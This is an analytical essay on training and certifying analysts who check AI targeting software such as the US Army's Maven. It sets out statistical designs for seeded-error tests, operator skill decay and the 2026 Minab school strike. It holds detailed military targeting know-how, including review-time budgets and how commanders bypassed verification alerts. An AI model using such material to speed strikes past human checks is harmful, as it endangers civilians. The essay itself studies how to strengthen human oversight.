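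Hours of practice are a poor guide to competence. In 2014 Brooke Macnamara and her colleagues combined the results of many studies and found that deliberate practice accounted for 26 per cent of the differences in performance in games but less than 1 per cent in professions. Practice is harder to measure in a profession than in chess, which may explain part of the gap, but the result is a good reason to test operators as well as record how long they have trained.

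The US Army planned an eight-hour course for Maven operators in March 2026. Eight hours cannot fairly be compared with 31 months, because a Patriot course trains newcomers as air-defence operators, while most Maven users already have a trade. An imagery analyst can already recognise vehicles from above, and a fires officer knows what each weapon can do. They need to learn how to use the software and what mistakes it makes.

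A closer comparison is a qualified air traffic controller who moves to another centre. The controller knows the job but not the local airspace, and has to start the on-the-job training again, though they may finish it faster than a beginner. An analyst who moves to Maven is in much the same position. By that standard, the analyst needs supervised work with the new system followed by a test, which would take far less than 31 months but much more than a day.

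### What the Maven courses teach

The head of the Army's Maven training plan told Stenson in March, "We need to deliver training as quickly as possible". By June the operator course had shrunk to six hours, according to the Mission Command Center of Excellence's *MCCoE Maven Smart System training prepares 166th RSG for upcoming missions* (2026). The centre, which runs the training, also offers a two-hour overview for senior leaders, a manual with 70 tutorial videos, an AI chatbot for questions about procedures, and a 40-hour course for "builders", who make their own applications in Maven.

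In the first week of June, the centre's instructors taught the operator and builder courses to twelve soldiers from a support group in Puerto Rico. The group had no immediate access to Maven before the visit, and its next exercise began the day after the courses ended. The operator course covered maps and how to layer data on them. Six hours of training may be enough for a unit that mainly wants to know where its people and supplies are, since it will soon find out if the map is wrong. An analyst who confirms targets may never learn of a mistake, but the published curriculum lists no separate course for that job.

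Builders learn to bring data into Maven, transform it and display it. *MTC instructors develop advanced Maven Smart System skills* (Stenson, 2026) describes a five-day pilot in May for instructors from 11 Army training centres. Each instructor brought a real problem from a unit and finished with a project. One participant, who leads a team that writes operations orders, wanted AI to reproduce the expertise of more than 250 specialists. The Army plans an advanced course that will give graduates a formal skill qualification.

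*New Army Command and General Staff College course creates AI sharpshooters* (Hauck, 2026) describes a new 48-hour elective on AI that 130 officers took at the Army's staff college. Nearly two thirds of the officers had little or no experience of using AI in operations. They learned how language models work and then built AI agents for their next units. The college expects nearly three times as many graduates with these skills next year and will move some of the lessons into the compulsory course.

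The instructors compared AI to a rifle, which soldiers learn to take apart so that they know what to do when it malfunctions. This is a sound reason to teach officers how a model works. But an officer may not notice a model's error as quickly as a soldier notices a jammed rifle, because a false answer can still be fluent.

None of the Army's public accounts of these courses mentions a test of whether students catch wrong output. Such tests may exist, since some of the teaching is classified and units may run their own. Still, the Army describes success in terms of what graduates can build. Builder courses add to the need for testing, because an application that a captain builds in a week has its own errors, which neither Maven's developers nor the captain's colleagues have seen before, and a certificate for the standard software would not cover that application.

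### What the rules require

The Geneva Conventions require states to teach their armed forces the law of armed conflict, but they do not mention software. The most detailed American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires the armed services to certify that they have trained operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They must also review the training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand what a system can and cannot do in realistic conditions. Before some autonomous weapons enter service, senior officials must approve them and verify that the training has been shown to work.

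The directive does not specify a number of training hours or a pass mark. For most weapons, a service could probably comply by recording that everyone had attended an approved course.

The directive also seems to leave out most decision support. It applies only to weapon systems, and it defines an operator as someone who operates a platform or a weapon system. But its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes one that points out possible targets to the operator or ranks those already selected. The same function therefore falls under the directive when it is part of a missile battery, but apparently not when it runs in separate software such as Maven. An analyst who confirms Maven's labels at a headquarters would not count as an operator.

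CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should close this gap by treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system. That would bring the analyst's training under the directive. It might also cover much ordinary planning software, so the Pentagon would have to say where the weapon system begins. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends a narrower revision, but agrees that AI which advises people before anyone aims a weapon is hard to fit into definitions written around the weapon.

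The Pentagon had a chance to settle the matter in 2026, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered it on 5 June to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no revised text appears to be public. The memorandum also ordered an AI curriculum for national security staff by 3 October, covering how to use AI systems in accordance with official guidance and what the systems' capabilities and limitations are. The requirement to teach limitations is welcome, but a lecture would be enough to meet it.

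A Senate draft of the annual defence bill would go further, forbidding the armed forces to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the draft does not explain what those levels are. An analyst at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, noted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that such proposals would extend governance to the decision-support software that American forces used to plan strikes on Iran.

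The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, covers military AI in general, including decision support. Its endorsers agree to train the people who use these systems or approve their use to understand the systems' limits, make judgements suited to the context and reduce the risk of automation bias. This comes closer than Directive 3000.09 to describing what a Maven analyst needs, but the declaration is not legally binding, and endorsers do not have to show that their training works.

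British policy also reaches beyond weapons. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires that the relevant people understand AI systems and their outputs. Its 2024 directive on AI, JSP 936, calls for "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website. An examiner could build a test more easily on the duty to understand outputs than on the duty to oversee them, because a person can oversee outputs without understanding them.

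The UN talks on autonomous weapons concern a different class of system, and any treaty they produce would probably leave out software that only advises people. In 2023 the governments' expert group agreed that states should, where necessary, give human operators appropriate training and instructions. In September 2025, 42 states jointly supported moving to negotiations based on the group's draft text. The UN had hoped for a binding treaty by 2026, but Just Security reported in July that governments still disagreed about which weapons it should cover.

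A Pentagon official told NOTUS that operators and their commanders, not the software, must answer for whether they use an AI tool lawfully. If so, operators should at least know how often they miss the tool's mistakes. The US military already certifies people for specific steps in targeting, such as measuring a target's coordinates for a precision weapon. It could also certify people to check an AI system's output.

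### A certification test with seeded errors

Suppose the analyst from the earlier examples has finished training and the force is deciding whether to let them confirm vehicle labels. The examiner assembles 590 nominations from the current version of the software, using images that neither the analyst nor the developers have seen. Of the 590 nominations, 59 are wrong. The analyst may accept each nomination, reject it or ask for more evidence. At the normal pace of 50 a shift, the test takes 12 shifts.

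| The analyst's response | If the nomination is wrong | If the nomination is right |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts it | Accepted error | Correct |
| Rejects it | Correct | Lost good nomination |
| Asks for more evidence, then decides | Scored on the final decision | Scored on the final decision, and counted as a delay |

The test should have separate pass marks for accepted errors and for lost good nominations, and analysts should have to meet both. The examiner should also limit delays, because an analyst who sends every vehicle for a second drone pass will catch a lot of errors but bring the targeting staff's work to a halt.

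A test needs many seeded errors to show that an analyst rarely misses one. If an analyst misses a share *m* of wrong nominations, and each is an independent trial, the chance of catching all *n* of them is (1 − *m*)^*n*. An analyst who misses 13.9 per cent of errors has a 5 per cent chance of catching 20 out of 20, so after a perfect score on 20 errors the examiner can be 95 per cent confident only that the true miss rate is below about 14 per cent. In general, the upper limit on the miss rate after a perfect score, at 95 per cent confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 divided by *n*.

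The examiner can allow a miss or two, but then needs a longer test to reach the same confidence.

| To show with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below | Seeded errors needed if the analyst misses none | If the analyst misses one | If the analyst misses two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

A short test that allows no misses also fails many good analysts. An analyst who misses only 2 per cent of errors has a 30 per cent chance of catching 59 out of 59, so about seven in ten such analysts would fail. If the test has 124 errors and permits two misses, the same analyst passes 55 per cent of the time. This longer test gives the commander the same assurance about everyone who passes, but it takes twice as many shifts.

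The examiner can use the same test to measure more precisely how often the analyst rejects correct nominations, because it contains 531 of them. If the analyst rejects ten, the observed rate is 1.9 per cent, and the true rate is probably no higher than about 3 per cent. Tests in which correct nominations far outnumber wrong ones will always measure excessive suspicion more precisely than excessive trust.

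A 5 per cent miss rate is a demanding standard. Only the Berlin students who had already seen the aid fail came close to it, and their checks were much easier. When most trained analysts miss the standard, a force that needs them working will be tempted to lower the pass mark. It would do better to keep the mark and add another independent check of the nomination, since the result implies that one analyst's approval is not enough.

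The test will also overestimate how well the analyst catches errors on the job, because one in ten of its nominations is wrong and people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common. At a rate of one in 200, an analyst would have to review 11,800 nominations to see 59 wrong ones. That would take 236 shifts, or about a working year, so examiners cannot certify individuals at realistic error rates.

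The 59 errors must also be of different kinds, because an analyst who catches 59 mislabelled water tankers has shown skill only with water tankers. To show a miss rate below 5 per cent separately for tankers, inflatable decoys, old images, duplicated reports and wrong coordinates, the examiner would need 59 of each, or 295 altogether. The examiner also needs a separate test, on footage without yellow boxes, of whether analysts spot launchers that the software failed to label. Judgements about excessive civilian harm have no answer key, so an examiner cannot certify them by counting errors caught.

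### Pooling results across a unit

A unit can overcome some of these limits by combining its members' results. If 30 analysts each face 20 seeded errors, the unit has 600 trials. If none of them misses an error, the commander can be 95 per cent confident that the average miss rate is below 0.5 per cent, although each analyst's own score is still consistent with a miss rate of nearly 14 per cent.

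Pooling results also lets a unit test analysts at realistic error rates. Sixty analysts could each review 200 nominations, one of which is wrong. This would take each analyst four shifts and give the unit 60 errors to measure, at about the rate seen on duty. If analysts catch 95 per cent of errors in the certification test but only 70 per cent here, the commander learns how far certification overstates performance. The examiner should not tell analysts how many errors to expect, since anyone who knew there was only one would stop looking after finding it.

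A low average can hide one dangerously unreliable analyst, though. Suppose the 30 analysts miss 12 of the 600 errors. The average miss rate is 2 per cent, and the true average is probably not much above 3. But 12 people could have missed one error each, or one person could have missed 12 out of 20, and that person may work alone at night. The unit therefore has to report the spread of individual scores along with the average, and retest anyone who misses unusually many errors.

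If everyone gets the same 20 errors, the 600 trials come from only 20 situations. If one situation is unusually hard, most of the 30 analysts will miss it, and the formula for independent trials will no longer apply. Each analyst should get a different selection from a larger set, which also makes it harder to pass on the answers.

The examiner can also pool one person's results over time. Five seeded errors a month would give 60 in a year, enough to show a miss rate below 5 per cent without taking the analyst away from work for 12 shifts in a row. But the pooled result is meaningful only if the analyst and the software stay much the same during the year, which is doubtful for both.

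### Losing the skill while the software does the work

An analyst who passes certification may be less skilled within a year, even after working regularly. Hawley and colleagues cite the psychologist Gary Klein, who argued that software that filters information can damage expertise in several ways. Experts can no longer find the details they used to base decisions on. Beginners learn more slowly because they never see which details go with which situations. Both may get used to waiting for the machine to show them information, and lose the ability to search for themselves or never develop it.

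A recent medical study gives some idea of how much skill operators could lose after they start using AI. Doctors at four Polish centres began using AI that marks possible polyps on the video during a colonoscopy, much as Maven puts boxes around vehicles. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared the colonoscopies these doctors did without AI before and after its introduction. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so other changes between the two periods may explain the fall. But the doctors were experienced, and the later colonoscopies took place within months of the AI's introduction.

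Some skills last better than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner, a NASA psychologist, and his colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with various parts of the automation switched off. The pilots could still scan their instruments and fly by hand fairly well, even those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. A 1998 review by Winfred Arthur and colleagues similarly found that people lose mental skills faster than physical ones when they stop using them, which matters for analysts because their work is almost entirely mental.

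Analysts who check the software's work need to keep the skill it has taken over, because they recognise a mislabelled tanker with the same skill that they would use to identify a vehicle unaided. Letting a skill lapse is reasonable where the software is dependable and a mistake would be obvious, and armies no longer train people to plot artillery fire with a slide rule. The software may also become unavailable when it is needed. The White House memorandum requires agencies to make sure that no company can switch off an AI system on which troops depend, but an enemy could still cut off access by jamming a data link or breaking into a network.

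The obvious remedy is regular practice without the system. An analyst might spend one shift a month searching recorded footage with the system's boxes hidden and labelling the vehicles by hand. Using recordings avoids slowing live work and lets the instructor compare the analyst's labels with known answers. As with training time in general, the score matters more than the hours. If an analyst's monthly score holds steady, one shift is enough, and if it falls, they need more. No study has established how much unaided practice targeting analysts need, so a force would have to find out from its own records.

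Casner and colleagues found that pilots kept their mental skills better when they stayed engaged with the flight while the automation was on. Judging each vehicle before reading its label could similarly help analysts keep their skills on ordinary shifts. But supervisors cannot easily check that analysts keep doing this, so it can supplement the monthly shift but not replace it.

### Re-examination and software updates

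Israeli Patriot operators had to pass periodic hands-on examinations after they qualified, and anyone who failed automatically lost alert status. This took the decision away from commanders, who will find reasons to keep a colleague on the roster after one bad day if they are short of people. An analyst who fails could similarly keep working under supervision but lose the power to confirm a nomination alone until they pass again. Commanders and fires officers who act on AI output should take an examination suited to their own decisions.

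The penalty makes it more important that the examination is fair. Suppose each analyst must catch all 20 seeded errors in a test every three months. A very good analyst, who misses 2 per cent of errors, would fail one time in three. Allowing two misses would give far more sensible results.

| The analyst's true miss rate | Chance of passing with no misses allowed | Chance of passing with two misses allowed |
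|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 99% |
| 10% | 12% | 68% |
| 20% | 1% | 21% |

The lenient version almost never fails a very good analyst, and it catches about four in five of those whose miss rate has risen to 20 per cent. An analyst at that level would have only about a 4 per cent chance of passing twice in a row. The lenient version detects small declines poorly, so the unit would still need the longer test once a year. The examiners should come from outside the unit, because a commander whose analysts could lose their status has a reason to prefer easy questions.

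When software is updated, it may be unclear whether an operator's certificate still applies. Directive 3000.09 requires the armed services to retest a weapon's software after changes, to make sure that its critical safety features still work. It does not require them to retest operators, only to review operators' training from time to time. Yet an update that improves the software on average can make the operator worse at catching its mistakes, if it removes the ones the operator had learned to look for and introduces others.

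A force could tie each certificate to a version of the software. Most updates would leave the certificate valid, because a change such as a moved menu does not affect an analyst's ability to tell a tanker from a launcher. If trainers rerun their library of scenarios after an update and find that the software's pattern of errors has changed, they could brief the analysts on the change and give them the short examination, with seeded errors of the new kinds. Until an analyst passes, a second person would check any nomination of the affected type. A new underlying model, such as the replacement for Claude in Maven's language functions, would call for the full test.

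The time testing takes limits how thorough and how frequent it can be. If one nomination in ten is wrong, the short examination takes four shifts and the full one takes 12. If the software changes every 90 days, as Maven did at the 18th Airborne Corps, a full examination for every version would take nearly a fifth of an analyst's working time. Only those whose judgement feeds into decisions on force need to take it, and they are probably a small part of Maven's more than 100,000 users. To show a miss rate below 1 per cent, an analyst would have to review 2,990 nominations over about 60 shifts, or 12 working weeks, and by then the next version would be almost due.

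## The Minab school strike and the limits of training

An analyst who passes every certification test can still approve an attack on a school if the official record lists it as a naval base and nobody checks. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. Published accounts describe a long series of errors before the strike. Better training could have corrected some of them, but others were outside the operators' control.

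### What is known about the strike

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, and most of what follows comes from officials who spoke anonymously. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that, according to preliminary findings, the United States was responsible. American forces were attacking a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), an elite branch of Iran's armed forces, and the school building had once been part of that base. Officers at Central Command had created the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The Washington Post (2026) also attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error, which would mean that the missiles hit the location their planners had selected.

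Bloomberg published the fullest investigations, in June and September. ИноСМИ's *Обо всем знали* (2026), a Russian translation of the June investigation, reports that Admiral Cooper appointed an Air Force general from outside Central Command to lead the inquiry, and that the command received the results in April. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reports that Cooper said in May the inquiry was "coming to an end". O'Connor notes that the inquiry was still unpublished in late November.

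The government has not formally accepted blame, although the Associated Press (2026) quotes an official as saying that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. President Trump said in July that a mistake or old intelligence was possible, but he doubted any report could be conclusive.

Sources differ on the number of dead, but in every count cited here most were children. O'Connor gives 156 civilians dead, including 120 children. Bloomberg's June investigation reported almost 200 dead, including 120 children, and its September investigation reported more than 150, including at least 123 children. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cites Iranian state media's count of 168 children and 14 adults. Accounts of the missiles also differ. Bloomberg reported that two hit the school and the ground beside it, while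 Just Security describes a third strike close by.

### A target record that nobody corrected

The school stood less than 100 yards from an IRGC naval installation. An Amnesty International study of satellite images found that a wall appeared between the two at some point from 2013 to 2016 (cited in Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). The school later had its own entrances, a playground and sports markings (Chennamkulath, 2026, *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*). The official target database still listed the site as an IRGC facility. The database dates from the 1980s, and staff update it largely by hand.

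An officer who took coordinates from the record would have seen an ordinary military target. Training could have made the officer doubt the record only if a picture or a second source contradicted it. Semafor reports that reviewers with outdated information had little reason for doubt unless they compared current satellite photos with older ones. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that recent images unmistakably showed a school, with painted walls and play areas. Both can be right, because an officer who opened a recent image would probably have recognised a school, but the record alone gave no reason to look for one.

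The age of the imagery may be a weak excuse. Targeting staff reportedly used pictures that were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. The wall was at least two years old by then, and an intelligence analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed. A reviewer trained to study a building before reading its label might therefore have questioned what the old pictures showed. But nobody has published the pictures or established who opened them before the strike.

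The analyst who noticed the change did much of what a trainer would hope for. The analyst recorded it in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not linked to the official database that staff use to develop targets. At least two such tools have never been linked to it, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The New York Times had reported earlier that the analyst also told one person that the building looked like a school. Commanders never received the information.

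Better training might have taught the analyst to check after a month whether the official record had changed. It would have done little to help an officer reading that record in 2026, who had no reason to suspect that a correction existed in another system. Linking the two systems would have helped every later reader of the record, whatever their training.

Bloomberg's sources also said that staff reviewed the site several times after 2019 without correcting the database. These reviews are the best evidence of a training failure, because they happened before the war, when reviewers should have had more time. But when several people miss the same thing, their instructions may be at fault. If reviewers only have to confirm that the coordinates match the building on file, the site will pass every review even if the building is a school. The published accounts do not describe what these reviewers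 had to check.

### Warnings, software and missing staff

CNN reported in July that alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform had warned staff to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Senior commanders bypassed the alerts and approved the strikes. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

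If that account is right, a more skilful analyst could have changed little, because people with more authority overrode alerts that had already warned of the doubt an analyst is supposed to raise. Training for commanders might have helped, such as an exercise where they skip the same check and then see who was in the building. But these commanders seem to have accepted a known risk to move faster, and a course on the limits of software does not address that choice.

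Some other staff at Central Command mistakenly expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence on its own, according to *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), a Russian-language account of Bloomberg's September investigation. This misunderstanding is the strongest argument from Minab for operator training. An instructor can explain in a minute that a clean map does not mean anyone has checked the records behind it, then test the class with a nomination based on an old record. Trained operators would still have needed someone with the time and the images to check the records.

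It is unclear how the ignored alerts fit with the belief that Maven would supply them. The alerts may have appeared only to people who build target records, while others saw the finished target without them. In that case, an operator could have been reassured by seeing no warning, even though a colleague had already dismissed one.

Maven's share of the blame is disputed. The Decoder writes that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but former military leaders told Semafor that fixed sites usually come from Central Command's long-standing list. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike. The published accounts describe a false record that passed through the system, rather than a computer-vision model mistaking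 a school for a naval building, so practice with mislabelled vehicles would not have prepared operators for this failure.

American targeting doctrine also has an optional step called target vetting, in which intelligence staff check the evidence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip this step before the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unknown whether anyone started the optional vetting. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a career field that had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and said he could hardly find people to do the work by 2017. A force can fix that shortage through training, but this takes years and works only if the force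 keeps the jobs open.

The Pentagon had been cutting the staff who worked to protect civilians. Bloomberg reported that these groups had shrunk by about 90 per cent, and that Central Command's had gone from ten people to one. None of these groups checked the Minab site before the strike. Captain Tim Hawkins, the command's spokesman, denied that only one person had the job but gave no other number, according to TribLIVE. A former official told the outlet that work had stopped on updating the no-strike lists, which record places that forces must not attack. The lists were out of date before the cuts, so a full staff might have missed the school too.

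### How many minutes each target could get

No public source gives the number of people who reviewed the first day's targets or the time they spent, but a rough estimate of the time available is possible for any assumed number of reviewers. If each reviewer spends ten hours a day on reviews, every nomination gets one reviewer, and the reviewers share the work evenly, the minutes available for each nomination equal 600 times the number of reviewers, divided by the number of nominations.

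| Nominations in a day | 1 reviewer | 10 reviewers | 20 reviewers | 50 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 340, the average over the first 38 days | 1.8 minutes | 18 minutes | 35 minutes | 88 minutes |
| 1,000, the first day | 36 seconds | 6 minutes | 12 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 24,000, the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, day and night | 1.5 seconds | 15 seconds | 30 seconds | 75 seconds |

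These figures overstate the time available for each review, because the first two rows count only targets that American forces struck, and reviewers must also have looked at some that commanders rejected. Giving every nomination two independent reviewers would halve that time.

Suppose a check thorough enough to identify the school takes 30 minutes. The reviewer finds the date of the image on file, compares that image with a recent one, and looks up the location on a public map. With 20 reviewers on the first day, there would be 12 minutes for each target. They could fully check 400 of the 1,000 targets, or divide the time equally and fully check none.

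Training would help here, but adding staff would help more. If practice cut each check from 30 minutes to 20, the same staff would finish 600 checks. Doubling the staff without new training would raise that to 800. Reviewers could also check the oldest records first, in which case a site with seven-year-old imagery would probably have come up early. This would take no extra staff or time, as long as the screen shows the image date.

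But little of this time pressure applied to the school, which had stood in the same place for years. Checking 1,000 fixed sites for 30 minutes each takes 500 hours. Ten reviewers working ten-hour days could do this in five days, and 25 could do it in the last 48 hours before the war, when a final human review usually takes place. That is a modest staff for a campaign of this size, so on these assumptions the shortage of time came from decisions about staffing and priorities.

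The half-hour estimate assumes that a recent image is available. Satellites had recorded the changes at Minab for almost a decade, but the work may be far slower elsewhere. Starting in 2017, American intelligence staff spent more than a year collecting new images and other intelligence to update several thousand outdated target records in North Korea. If "several thousand" means 3,000 and the year had 250 working days, they updated about 12 a day. At that pace, 1,000 targets would take four months.

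Mobile targets have to be reviewed during the battle, so the daily figures in the table do apply to them. A launcher that appears at noon may leave at 12:30. Software can save hours by gathering the evidence, but a person still needs minutes to look at it.

### What Central Command changed afterwards

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, according to *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and contradictions, and help analysts determine whether a building is used by civilians or the military. The command has also added more public information about civilian activity and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Pentagon officials say people still make the decisions.

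These changes address the errors at Minab more directly than a new course would. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 records are badly out of date and that reviewers working alone would find six of them. If the software flags 16 of the 20 and reviewers follow up every flag, they miss only four, even if they stop checking everything else. The command would be worse off than before only if the software flagged fewer than six.

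The remaining four could be the hardest to find, though, because they may lack the public traces that a school leaves, such as a website or a painted playground. A family living above a workshop may leave none, and reviewers who have come to expect a flag will have less reason to look. Before the strike, some staff wrongly believed that Maven would warn them about old intelligence. That belief is now partly true, so it is more tempting to rely on. Trainers should therefore include nominations with stale records that the software fails to flag.

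False alarms are another danger. Many target records are old, so the software might flag half of the 1,000. Following up 500 flags at 30 minutes each would take 250 hours, and a commander in a hurry could bypass them, as commanders reportedly did in February.

Maven also cannot correct the official intelligence databases, so an analyst who discovers through the new checks that a building is a school still needs someone to change the official record. Otherwise the correction could remain in one system while staff plan from another, as happened with the 2019 note.

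The command has been slower to share what it learned from the strike. Within a week, analysts had finished the first two stages of the usual damage assessment, which cover what the missiles hit. Three sources told Cohen that, as of early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, a wide review of all the intelligence. They also said that only a few officers could read the inquiry's interviews, although commanders still launching strikes might have used them to avoid similar mistakes. A US official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time. In either case, instructors cannot build a good exercise from the strike because they are not allowed to see its details.

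### Early use of Maven in Somalia

The Minab strike alone cannot establish whether AI decision support makes civilian deaths more or less common when people approve each strike. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for the monitoring group Airwars, examines how civilian harm in Somalia changed after Maven's computer vision software arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle, an airbase used by American special forces. Developers had trained the software on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. The study reports that harm increased and finds no evidence that the software reduced it.

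That result counts against the promise that better detection would spare civilians, but it does not establish that Maven caused the increase. The Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used the software, so outsiders cannot compare strikes with and without it. President Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, and American forces carried out more strikes in both 2018 and 2019. Those changes could have increased civilian deaths regardless of the software. Counts of civilian deaths in areas held by the armed group Al Shabaab are also uncertain. The 2017 models were early versions, so the study is weak evidence about Maven today.

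Shabibi also describes a 2019 strike in Syria, during the raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died, and a third, a farm labourer called Barakat, lost his right arm. He says they were on their way home from work. The US military rejected his claim that they were civilians harmed by mistake.

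If he is right, the software was correct in the narrow sense that there was a vehicle on the road. People had to judge whether its passengers were a threat, and the detection added that decision in the middle of a raid without giving them more time to make it.

### Whether training can make human review effective

Supporters of training think the operator's judgement is the part of the system most worth improving. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) argues that the war showed how much AI can speed up targeting, and that analysts must still know when to question a machine's recommendation. The case of the 2019 analyst, who found the school that everyone else missed, supports this view. So do the Berlin experiments, in which practice with errors made students check an automated aid more thoroughly.

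People have also been better than Maven at recognising objects. Air Force Times reports that, in Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024, analysts were 84 per cent accurate and Maven was about 60 per cent accurate, with Maven's accuracy falling below 30 per cent in bad weather. The gap may have closed since. If it has, a reviewer adds less by looking at the same picture than by looking for evidence the software doesn't have.

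Critics reply that a reviewer's skill matters little when the reviewer has no time to use it. At a hearing on 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, adds that one design flaw can have outsized effects because software now does so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations.

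On this view, an organisation can cause over-reliance, as can an individual's automation bias. Feldstein thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success. In a command that counts targets struck, an analyst has an incentive to approve a nomination rather than delay it by asking for another image. If the civilian-harm staff have gone and the alerts can be bypassed, the analyst may have nobody to ask and little reason to think that asking would help. An analyst in this position could approve almost every nomination even while knowing how often the software is wrong.

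Critics' most serious charge is that when operators have little time for each target, training mainly shifts the blame to them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, examined 41 policies that require human oversight and concluded in 2022 that people are largely unable to provide it. He argues that such policies can make flawed software look acceptable. An army that certifies an analyst and then allows 36 seconds for each target has a signed record that the analyst knew the risks.

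The known facts about Minab support the critics. Someone noticed the school, and software reportedly flagged the intelligence as old, but the organisation lost the first warning and overrode the second. A more skilled reviewer at the last stage might have saved the school, but only by looking at the right image and having a commander who was willing to listen. Still, the institutional remedies also depend on skilled people. Linking two databases passes on a correction only if an analyst has noticed the error, and a compulsory review would achieve very little if the reviewers couldn't recognise a school from above.

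Several proposals would change the conditions of the work. Some targeting experts want databases to be linked and automatically compared with public maps, with a person examining any mismatch. The Pentagon plans to replace the old database with a more automated one, but the project is years late. Larry Lewis, the former adviser on civilian harm, wants armed forces to ask suppliers for tools that prevent such harm, which he says they rarely do. He warns that AI that merely copies current military tasks can speed up the false assumptions behind many past civilian deaths. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called for reform and accountability, and argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. That legal duty falls on those who plan and decide on an attack, so having a well-trained analyst does not fulfill it for them.

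A command could also make it harder to skip a check. A target whose record is older than a set limit could stay blocked until someone has compared the record with a recent image. A commander who wanted to strike sooner would have to sign for the exception and give a reason, so that investigators would know whom to question after a mistake.

Certification could limit pace in the same way if the certificate stated the pace at which the analyst passed. The test in the previous section ran at 50 nominations a shift, or 12 minutes each in a ten-hour day, so passing it does not show that an analyst can review 100. A commander who orders a faster pace than the certificate states would need to add reviewers, accept fewer targets, or take responsibility in writing for the errors that the analyst no longer has time to find.
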